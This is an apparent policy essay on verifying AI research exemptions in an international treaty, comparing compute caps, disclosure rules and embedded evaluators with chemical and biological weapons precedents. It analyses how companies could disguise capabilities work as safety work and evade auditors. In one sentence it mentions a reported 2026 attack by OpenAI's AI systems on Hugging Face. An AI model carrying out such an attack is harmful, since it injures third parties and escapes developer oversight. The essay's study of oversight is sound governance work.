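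Any appeal would have to be quick. Australia's case took almost four years, and JARPA II continued in the meantime. If an AI appeal took that long, the models an honest laboratory wanted to study would be obsolete by the end, and a dishonest laboratory would have time to finish its work. Large training runs should wait for the outcome, since nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a finished model. Small experiments could usually continue during an appeal because they would do less harm if the reviewers eventually rejected them.

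### Small laboratories and academics

An application that a large company can give to its lawyers and engineers might take a doctoral student a month of a three-year project. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that AI rules should impose little burden if the feared risks never appear, and should not put more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage. It also warns against creating a regulator that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. A licensed list could easily have that effect, because regulators tend to know and trust established companies.

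The simplest way to protect research is to require no review for projects below a set amount of compute. The approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues would let a university team run a pilot study of models that deliberately fail tests. Westover and Sheffield are not concerned about work that uses little compute, so their approach would have a similar effect. But some small projects can be dangerous, so the agreement would need to explicitly restrict work such as tuning a model to help with weapons.

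A size limit also does not help academics who need to study the most capable models. They would usually have to work with a company that has permission to hold one, and the company might not welcome research that made its product look dangerous. The regulator could reduce this dependence by letting universities hold their own licenses and use a company's models under supervision.

A licensed university could approve routine projects through its own review committee, as universities already do for experiments on people and animals. Unlike the animal-experiments committee at South Africa's Roodeplaat laboratory, this committee would have to ask what the finished product could do and who would keep it. For a small project, the researcher could answer both questions in two pages.

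## Limits on the amount of exempt research

Even a careful review committee can be deceived, so negotiators can also limit how much exempt research anyone may do. Someone who misused the entire allowance would then gain little. Inspectors would have to measure amounts, which is easier than judging motives. The Chemical Weapons Convention has included such a limit since it took effect in 1997, and Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal would set a similar limit on AI companies' compute.

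### The one-tonne rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but lets states keep small amounts of the chemicals used in them. Its strictest rules cover Schedule 1, a list of very dangerous chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a state to have Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in amounts those purposes justify. A state may never hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

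The limit therefore applies in addition to a purpose test. A state that held 900 kilograms without a permitted purpose would be breaking the treaty. If inspectors found two tonnes, it would be breaking the treaty whatever its purpose.

The annex also limits where a state may make these chemicals.

| Place | Permitted purposes | Most it may make in a year | Declarations and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
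| A single small-scale facility | All four | Whatever fits within the national tonne | Yes |
| One further facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | No |

At the small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 liters, and the vessels larger than 5 liters may hold no more than 500 liters in total. The production lines must not run continuously. These rules help when inspectors are away, because a government could empty a storeroom before a visit but would have more trouble hiding a factory-sized reactor.

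The last row of the table does not cover protective work. A medical laboratory may make 50 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical without telling any international body, but a state that wants 50 grams to test gas masks must make it at a declared facility. An AI agreement could copy this distinction by letting a university team study the internals of a small model without reporting it, while a laboratory that tuned a model to help with weapons would have to declare the work however little compute it used.

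A state must submit a description of a new small-scale facility, including an equipment list and detailed diagrams, at least 180 days before it opens. Every year the state declares what it plans to make there and why, and afterwards what it made, how much it used and the most it stored at any one time. Inspectors check these figures on site and may install monitoring instruments. At the 10-kilogram facilities, they also check that the amounts fit the declared purpose, so they still have to make some judgments about need.

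### The chemical limits in practice

By the end of March 2026, 24 states had declared the work they planned at Schedule 1 facilities that year, according to *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty. Three of them had missed the October deadline, by between eleven days and five weeks. Britain filed its plan six weeks early. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*, Britain also sends the OPCW a separate yearly report on its chemical defense program.

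The one-tonne limit is tiny compared with the old arsenals. By 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of about 70,494 tonnes of the most dangerous category of chemical weapons (OPCW, 2025). If all 24 states held a full tonne, their combined stock would be 0.03% of that amount. States also took 2.9 tonnes out of their weapons stocks for permitted purposes, and the treaty counts such withdrawals towards the yearly limit. The rule keeps a state from turning its protective research into a military arsenal, but it doesn't rule out smaller crimes, since a tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many people in a city and an assassin needs almost none.

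Inspectors made 11 visits to Schedule 1 facilities in 2024. The visits averaged about 21 inspector-days, compared with about eight at an ordinary chemical plant. If roughly 24 states had such facilities that year too, more than half of them received no visit.

The limits also depend on what states declare. Russia is not among the 24, and routine inspections cannot show whether a state that declares no facility actually has one. In suspicious cases, any party to the treaty can request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory, but Scher notes that none ever has. In 2024, the OPCW was still trying to fill gaps in declarations that Syria's government had begun making a decade earlier. A speaker told the UN Security Council in March 2026 that at least two sites OPCW teams had visited the previous year "could be declarable", according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting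 on 3/10/26* (2026).

A numerical limit also covers only the chemicals on the list. The parties first amended the list in 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, as the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) explains. The additions included the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had been used to poison a former Russian spy in England the year before. Using it as a weapon was already illegal, but the one-tonne limit had not applied to it.

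### Sharing out a company's compute

Dean and Larsen would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. They call the accounting system for these limits "verified compute allocation disclosures".

The company would log every job on its chips. For each research job, the log would record who ran it, any AI agent that started it, when and on which chips it ran, and the code and data it used. Staff would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and estimate how much capacity sat idle. The company would then classify the jobs and publish the share of compute that went to each use, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would include an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the company's auditor could not resolve and a random sample of project descriptions.

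Dean and Larsen illustrate the plan with two invented disclosures, one from a company at full speed and one from a company that has slowed down.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Detecting misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They put the slowed company's total use of compute for capabilities at 20%, apparently because they also count customer conversations that the company uses for training. Safety research nearly triples, but most of the freed compute goes to customers, which makes the slowdown easier for a company to afford.

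Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter limit of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very fast progress driven by AI systems that improve AI) by a year. They expect a year to be too short to prevent disaster and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. They also say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

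A simple calculation gives a similar delay. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and the company cuts the share it uses for capabilities research from 64% to 15%, that research will use as much compute as before after about 13 months. By contrast, the chemical limit stays at one tonne however much a country's chemical industry grows. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, which would not loosen as the company's compute grows.

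### How much misuse a cap would allow

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) addresses how to count development compute in a way that is hard to game and does not discourage companies from managing risks. A separate allowance for safety work helps avoid discouraging risk management, but companies could falsely label other development as safety work.

The possible damage is easy to calculate. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and may use 20 for capabilities research and 11 for safety research. If it secretly uses a fraction *f* of the safety compute for capabilities research, it exceeds the cap by

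*f* × 11 / 20.

The last column of this table uses Gan's assumption that capabilities research advances with the square root of its compute. All the figures are the author's own.

| Part of the safety compute misused | Extra capabilities compute | Amount over the cap | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.1 units | 5.5% | 3% |
| Half | 5.5 units | 27.5% | 13% |
| All | 11 units | 55% | 24% |

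Even if the company's entire safety program were a cover for capabilities research, the cap would still limit such research to 31 units, less than half of the 64 the company used at full speed. The size of the reduction depends on the ratio of the safety share to the capabilities share. The earlier plan by Lifland and colleagues is more vulnerable to this kind of fraud because its safety share is at least five times as large as its allowance for capabilities research.

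The company could hide more capabilities research in its customer service compute than in its safety compute. If it secretly used a tenth of its 51 customer units for capabilities research, it would gain 5.1 units, almost as much as from misusing half of its safety compute. Biopreparat likewise relied more on civilian industry than on defensive research for its cover. Auditors who concentrated on the safety team could easily miss research hidden in customer service.

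### What auditors could miss

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. They worry most about companies using chips outside the logged system and classifying capabilities work as something else. Both could happen without an outright lie, since staff who want their project to continue will tend to choose the convenient label. Dean and Larsen would have companies explicitly deny both practices in a document with penalties for false statements, such as a financial filing. They expect chief executives would then check their companies more carefully.

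They argue that, with further measures, auditors could "limit error to ~6%, even under significant adversarial pressure". Their summary does not specify what the 6% is a percentage of. If it is 6% of all compute, the error is 6 units in 100, and a company could misuse half of its safety compute without the auditors being sure of it. If it is 6% of a 20-unit capabilities share, the error is only 1.2 units, and the auditors would notice the misuse of half of the safety compute but might still overlook the misuse of a tenth. Negotiators would need to know the error as a share of all compute, because a cheat can hide work in any category.

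An audit of the log also cannot find chips that never appear in it. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) has auditors check both that the compute they can see follows the claimed split and that there is no other compute. The second check resembles the search for undeclared chemical sites and would be hardest between rival states. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, checking only totals, such as the fraction of compute used for training, would probably not be enough to stop covert development. The paper calls for tamper-resistant evidence about individual jobs. Dean and Larsen's logs cover individual jobs, but the company being audited keeps them.

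### Ideas that need only eight chips

A quantity limit works well for nerve agents because an army needs a lot of them. But a new training method might come from a very small experiment, and whoever finds it can then use it on any number of chips.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how small such experiments can be. Scher's figure that eight H100s' worth of capacity was enough for about half the innovations in two leading models comes from this study. Barnett listed 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. For each one, Barnett estimated the total FLOP and the chip capacity used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

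Researchers limited to the total compute used for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could also have developed about half of the innovations. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires approval starting at 250 times that amount. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow the search for better methods dramatically.

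A safety exemption for a large company would be far larger. If the company had computing capacity equal to a million H100s, its 11% safety share would support almost 14,000 eight-chip experiments at once. Someone who diverted a thousandth of that share could run 13 of them, and an audit with an error near 6% would not detect the diversion.

Limits on the number of chips in one place would catch some work that limits on FLOP miss. A quarter of the innovations Barnett studied used a negligible number of FLOP, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, which researchers could check without training a whole model. But some of these still needed a lot of hardware, such as ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many chips, which needed the capacity of about 50 H100s. Limiting both chips and FLOP would resemble the chemical treaty, which limits the size of reaction vessels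 in addition to its one-tonne limit.

Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute the researchers used, since papers rarely report failed experiments, and later teams often had to test an idea again at a larger scale. The amount of hardware used to develop innovations also roughly doubled each year, and on that trend the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps near that level might slow progress. But researchers with little compute would learn to use it more carefully, and the study did not cover the later stages of training, where experiments may need less compute.

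A cap can at least make large tests scarce. That matters because, as Scher notes, several of the most important innovations help by different amounts at small and large scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a related argument for limiting research compute. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli thinks the true share is below half, because Anthropic would have had good reason to give its researchers more compute for testing their ideas as well.

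Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labor stayed the same, cutting capabilities compute from 64 units to 19 would reduce the pace of research to 58% of its original level. But if AI agents then tripled research labor, the pace would rise slightly above that original level. (Both results are the author's arithmetic.) This is a good reason to limit which models may do research as well as how much compute they get. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by elifland and romeo, rates compute caps as about as good as deployment lags, which keep the newest models out of AI research, or slightly better. Setting politics aside, elifland and romeo would use both, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect over the long term.

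## Disclosure of exempt research and the risk of spreading dangerous information

A compute limit restricts how much exempt research a laboratory may do, but outsiders will also want to know what the research is. Secrecy would make them suspicious, but full publication could teach a criminal how to get weapons advice out of a model. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have faced the same conflict since 1987. They handle it with a yearly report that covers who does biodefense work and where, but gives few details of the experiments.

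### The yearly biological reports

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed on confidence-building measures in 1986 to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) lists forms covering laboratories, biodefense programs, unusual outbreaks, scientific publications, laws, past offensive programs and vaccine factories. On the biodefense form, states are asked for the program's aims and funding and, for each main facility, the location, laboratory space, number of staff, publication policy and kinds of germs studied. A state with nothing to declare can say so on the cover page.

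Participation is rising from a low level. In August 2025 Daniel Feakes, the head of the treaty's support unit, told delegates that 113 states had reported in 2024, the most ever, according to a United Nations transcript (2025). That is about 60% of the 189 parties. Another 35 had never reported, down from 62 in 2020. Shearer and colleagues counted 104 reports for 2023, of which only 31 were public. The rest were available only to other governments.

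Few governments seem to use that access. When Feakes's unit polled about 60 national officials at a workshop in 2024, 7% said they regularly read other countries' reports and 29% said they never did. The sample was not representative, but the officials who attended were probably more interested than most. Nobody is formally assigned to analyze the reports either.

The reports have also omitted or misstated the most important facts. South Africa denied its offensive program in its reports, and the Soviet declaration of 1987 listed the Volgograd institute, which was then helping to make weapons. Even an honest official may write a false report, because in many countries, Feakes said, the people who fill in the forms have no legal power to demand information from other ministries. The most senior American officials, for instance, could not have declared the secret biodefense projects they did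 not know about.

Feakes warned delegates that the reports were never meant for judging whether a state complies with the treaty. But many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that collecting the information helped them understand their own country's research. Later investigators can also check a written declaration, as Gould and Folb did with South Africa's.

### Talks on better reports

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed fairly modest changes. The support unit would train officials, and states new to reporting could submit a few forms at a time. The parties would review the forms every five years and set up a platform for sharing lessons from voluntary measures. The section on confidence-building would not have required anyone to publish a report or assigned anyone to check one.

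Some delegations wanted to make the reports mandatory, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). Others worried that longer forms would lead to fewer reports. Russia wanted states to declare their military biomedical work in other countries, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). In February 2026 delegates were still arguing over whether the text should list such proposals.

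CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that parties to the Biological Weapons Convention settled on a compromise on August 21, which completed the section on confidence-building. But the agreement is provisional, and no state has to stand by it if the whole document fails. The group's last scheduled session opened on December 7. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a video message that day that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance. Any changes would go to a review conference in 2027. The parties last revised the confidence-building forms substantially in 1991.

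### What an AI laboratory could disclose

An AI agreement could require much more information than these forms do, but each additional detail carries a different risk. Suppose a company fine-tunes its best model on biology to learn how much the model could help someone who stole it. The table gives the author's own judgment of the widest audience that seems safe for each kind of information.

| What the company discloses | Widest audience | What this gives away |
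|---|---|---|
| That the project exists | The public | That the company has a model worth stealing |
| Its purpose and compute | The public, in round numbers; other governments, exactly | The company's priorities and the rough cost of such an experiment |
| Its methods | Inspectors | A way to make other models dangerous, and perhaps trade secrets |
| Its results | The public for the conclusion; inspectors for the details | Which dangerous tasks the model does well |
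| The tuned model | Inspectors, on the company's own computers | The dangerous capability itself |

Announcing an exempt project adds little risk, since criminals can already guess that leading companies run such tests. Secrecy can be more dangerous, because a rival who discovers a hidden safety experiment, such as the American hydronuclear experiments, has reason to assume it is cover for prohibited development.

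Disclosures are most useful when they state both the purpose of the research and the compute it uses. If a company says it is measuring one model's knowledge of biology but uses enough compute to train a new model, other governments can ask why. A rival company would learn roughly how much compute such a test takes, but not how to run it.

Methods are harder to classify because one project may produce both a better way to detect deception, which other developers should have, and a better way to elicit weapons advice, which they mostly should not. Sharing the elicitation method with other governments is also risky, since one of them might have a weapons program. Scher describes a possible solution in which an AI system would read a laboratory's code, experiment logs and documents, and report only findings about compliance, such as that the code contained a new training algorithm. Human inspectors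 would not see the code, but they would still need to be sure that the system had examined the right code every time and that nobody could trick it.

Companies already publish some conclusions about dangerous capabilities. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that four leading American developers disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their models often had more biological expertise than human experts. The public needs to know this, and a criminal learns little from it. Task-by-task scores and transcripts are riskier to publish because they could show an attacker where the model is most useful.

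Most safety research doesn't need this caution. For example, a team that trains a small model to give bad advice about cars should publish the methods, the results and the model itself so that other researchers can check the work.

### Review before work starts and before publication

Under pre-registration, laboratories would submit plans for sensitive research to the agreement's inspectors before starting. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidental violations, but it would also make violations harder to excuse. If inspectors later found a prohibited experiment, either they had approved it by mistake or the laboratory had evaded registration, which would itself be a flagrant violation.

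American universities already review plans for research on people, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews clinical trials, but both processes are slow. Scher thinks automation could make a similar review of AI research much faster, but it would still be difficult to predict what the research will lead to. A central register would also be a list of the world's most dangerous AI experiments, so the inspectors would have to guard it as carefully as the laboratories guard their models.

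In a pre-publication review, inspectors would read the results of controlled research at the end of a project and check them for anything prohibited. American law has two precedents. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapon designs secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of a patent application on national security grounds. Pre-publication review would be a major change for computer scientists. They sometimes work in public code repositories, so a review just before the final paper would come after the work was already visible to anyone.

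Under Scher's version, inspectors would check whether the work was restricted research. They would also need to ask whether a paper is dangerous to publish, because even legal research can be. A new jailbreak, for example, might pass Scher's check because it does not make any model more capable. Reviewers could ask researchers to warn the affected developers before publishing.

The power to stop a paper is easy to abuse. Scher warns that governments could use verification measures to suppress legitimate research. An official might delay a study showing that a model from a company the government favors is unsafe. It would help to set a deadline after which a paper could be published unless the reviewers had given a written reason against it.

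A cheaper option is to have laboratories keep meeting notes, code changes and records of computing jobs, and hand over whatever inspectors request. Scher thinks companies would accept this more readily than full-time auditors, but that it would provide weaker evidence. Inspectors have to know what to ask for, and a careful cheat will avoid writing some things down.

### Export rules that block sharing with inspectors

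Even a company that wants to show its results to foreign experts may need a license. American export rules cover some information about making dangerous germs and toxins, and they treat sharing it with a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American in a Manhattan office who shares AI prompts containing such information with a Canadian, which legally counts as an export to Canada.

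The Commerce Department's rules cover information with both civilian and military uses, and require no license for sharing some of it with the 43 members of the Australia Group, which cooperate to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's rules cover information about germs modified for military use, and require permission to share it with almost any foreigner. Permission can take a month or more, but companies try to finish their evaluations within weeks. Both sets of rules exempt some public information, but confidential test results generally do not qualify.

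A company in a hurry may therefore use only American testers, or test less. In October 2025 OpenAI complained to the White House about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorization. Bloomfield and colleagues propose exemptions for approved organizations, which would screen their staff, keep records of evaluations for the government and undergo audits. They also see some value in the present rules, because a company that releases a model able to give controlled information to foreigners might itself be liable for an illegal export, and so has a reason to test the model thoroughly.

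An international agreement would make the problem worse. The draft by Scher and colleagues would put a Chinese inspector beside an American one at large training runs. China is not in the Australia Group, so an American company could break American law by showing the Chinese inspector a detailed biology evaluation. Both departments can issue permits that cover several years of sharing with named people. Such permits might be enough for a small team of inspectors, but the governments would have to arrange them before the first inspection.

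### How much a random sample would catch

Inspectors could not study every exempt project closely. Dean and Larsen suggest that each company's regular compute report describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects outside capabilities research, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

Suppose cover work uses a share *f* of the exempt compute, and reviewers who see a cover project recognize it with probability *q*. Each draw then catches cover work with probability *fq*. All 30 draws miss with probability (1 − *fq*)^30, so the chance of at least one catch is

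1 − (1 − *fq*)^30.

The table shows the author's arithmetic for several cases.

| Share of exempt compute used as cover | Reviewers recognize all of it (*q* = 1) | Half (*q* = 0.5) | One in ten (*q* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 5% | 79% | 53% | 14% |
| 20% | over 99% | 96% | 45% |

A company that diverted a fifth of its exempt compute would run a serious risk of being caught, even with mediocre reviewers. But the sample is much less likely to catch small experiments. If cover work used a thousandth of the exempt compute, even perfect reviewers would catch it only 3% of the time. At a very large company, that thousandth would still be enough for a dozen of the eight-chip experiments that can yield new training methods. Inspectors could partly compensate by drawing a second sample in which every project, whatever its size, had the same chance of selection.

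The formula assumes that the log is complete, that someone other than the company draws the sample, and that each draw is independent. It also assumes that reviewers get a fresh chance to recognize cover work each time. On that assumption, six reports in a row would raise the chance of catching it from 53% to about 99%. But if the cover work is a single project with one convincing description, reviewers who believe it the first time will probably believe it again. The chance of catching it is then only 39% in the first report (half of 79%), and never rises above 50% over any number of reports.

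Reviewers also wrongly suspect honest projects. If they do so 5% of the time, a sample of 30 honest projects has a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A single suspicious description should therefore lead to a closer look at the project rather than an accusation.

### Mandatory disclosure and confidential review

The best argument for mandatory disclosure is that it makes failing to report a violation in itself. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention still disagree about whether they have to report at all, so a missing report proves little. Under a binding rule, other governments could object to a missing or false report without proving that the country responsible was building something forbidden. If the reports are also public, nobody has to rely on one group of officials to read them, which matters because so few officials read the biological weapons reports.

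But companies would write public descriptions cautiously, to protect trade secrets and avoid teaching anything dangerous. Readers might recognize one cover project in ten from a few bland sentences, while inspectors who could read the code and question the staff might recognize half. These rates are guesses, but if they are roughly right and 5% of the exempt compute goes to cover work, confidential review would raise the chance of catching it from 14% to 53%. Confidential review would also keep elicitation methods away from people who might misuse them.

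An agreement can require disclosure of exempt research without spreading dangerous information, because laboratories need not disclose everything to everyone. It could require them to publish the existence, purpose and approximate compute of every exempt project above a small size, but to show the methods and detailed results of hazardous projects only to inspectors. The inspectors could then publish how many projects they had examined, how many they had questioned and how many disputes remained open, without revealing anything useful to a criminal.

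Confidential review still requires governments to trust conclusions without seeing the evidence. Washington would be unlikely to trust an all-Chinese team's finding that a laboratory in Shanghai was doing only safety research, and Beijing would be just as wary of an all-American team in San Francisco, so each would want some of its own people on the review team.

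## Joint staffing, shared facilities and resident evaluators

The teams that visited Biopreparat in January 1991 had little time, and their hosts had prepared for them. An outsider who works in a laboratory every day is harder to mislead. Governments have given outsiders this kind of access by stationing inspectors at nuclear plants, paying another country's weapons scientists to do civilian research, and building uranium plants that several countries own together. These arrangements differ in how much of the work outsiders can see and whether they can stop it.

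### Resident inspectors

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, a precedent that Scher cites for AI. The inspectors can walk around the plant, sit in on meetings and read maintenance records without an appointment. They normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years, so that they don't get too close to its staff. An inspector who finds something dangerous tells the commission, which can order the reactor to shut down.

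This combination of access and power does not always work. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The plant had resident inspectors while the damage grew. The commission's staff had wanted the plant to shut down earlier to check for cracks, but the commission's inspector general concluded that they let it keep running largely to spare the owner the cost.

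In the draft AI agreement, *Article IX* would allow international auditors to work inside high-risk organizations, including "projects difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". Much exempt safety research would fit that description. The auditors could follow a project from week to week and notice if it drifted toward restricted work, but the clause doesn't let them halt it. Their information would go into reports for the Executive Council, where the United States and China would have to agree on what to do.

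### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee and reports on it independently. Unlike an ordinary tester, the evaluator can see how the company makes and uses its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught that year's attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The same argument applies to research exemptions used as cover for prohibited development, since testing a finished model doesn't show which team's compute produced it.

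Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would give outsiders this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started to do so with a team from METR. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

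METR had already spent two months there studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people from August 12 to October 29, with about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. The data it saw included training compute in each area of research, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An inspector could use figures like these to check whether compute labeled "safety" went to safety research.

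The access has already revealed a discrepancy that was embarrassing for the host. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR could also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

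The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, since METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's more serious fault was leaving its own doubts out of the public version, which nobody outside could have known without reading both versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

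Readers still have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

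### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access". On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four outside organizations. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Host and evaluator | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Internal tools and data, with employee-like access | Its own assessments, with redactions that Anthropic can require |
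| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested any redactions |
| OpenAI: METR | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent findings, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| OpenAI: Transluce | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | A report that leaves out results on internal-only models |
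| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request to see more, although Transluce may report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, as saying none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

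Some of these limits would be serious in a treaty. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator over lunch that a "safety" training run is a rehearsal for the next commercial model. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions. Transluce could not publish its results on a model that exists only inside the company, where prohibited development would most likely be, but it would give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under a treaty, they could go to inspectors instead.

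In its principles for outside assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security flaw, because early publication would help attackers. But evaluators who suspect a treaty violation should tell inspectors immediately, because a delay would give the laboratory time to hide the evidence.

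Apollo's four-month period began in November and Transluce's six-week period began in December, so neither has had time to report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right lets readers judge how much weight to give a favorable finding.

These evaluators can report on a project but cannot stop it, and the host can end the arrangement. Lifland supports Amodei's proposal for a law requiring all leading AI companies to admit embedded evaluators. But even a law would not make these evaluators acceptable to a rival state, because the companies chose organizations they already knew and had worked with. China would have little reason to accept METR's word about Anthropic, and the United States would not accept an evaluator chosen by a Chinese company.

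Joint work by government AI institutes is a slightly closer precedent for arrangements between states. The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The next month nine countries and the European Union, but not China, launched a network of such institutes. The network has since run joint tests, including some of AI agents, to compare methods. In these exercises the institutes tested models but did not observe the research behind them, so the results would reveal little about whether a safety program was cover for prohibited development.

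### The International Science and Technology Center

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists earned very little, and Western governments feared that Iran or North Korea would hire them. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) opened in Moscow in 1994 to offer them civilian work. *Article IX* traces it to the Nunn-Lugar program, an American effort to secure Soviet weapons and the facilities that made them. The United States, the European Union, Japan and other donors chose which of the scientists' proposals to fund and paid the scientists directly. Western laboratories were often partners in the projects. By the early 2010s the center had funded roughly 2,700 projects worth over $800 million, and more than 70,000 people had worked on them. Its grants went to institutes including Obolensk and Koltsovo.

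A foreign partner on such a project could get to know the people and see the equipment, which the visitors of 1991 had struggled to do. But many participants worked on these projects only part-time, and the donors could not see what they did the rest of the week. In 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits programs for the U.S. Congress, examined the ISTC and a sister center in Ukraine. It found that the State Department did not know how many senior weapons scientists there were or where they all worked. Critical institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defense were closed to the program. The State Department relied mostly on the centers' Russian and Ukrainian specialists to monitor the projects.

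The payments may still have done what they were meant to do. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for a 2005 article in *International Security*. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Syria, Iran or Iraq, but scientists with Western grants were less likely to say so. The survey measured only stated intentions, and scientists who won grants may have had better prospects at home anyway.

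The donors' only real power was to stop paying, and it weakened as Russia recovered. In 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal. Russia left in 2015, and the center moved to Kazakhstan.

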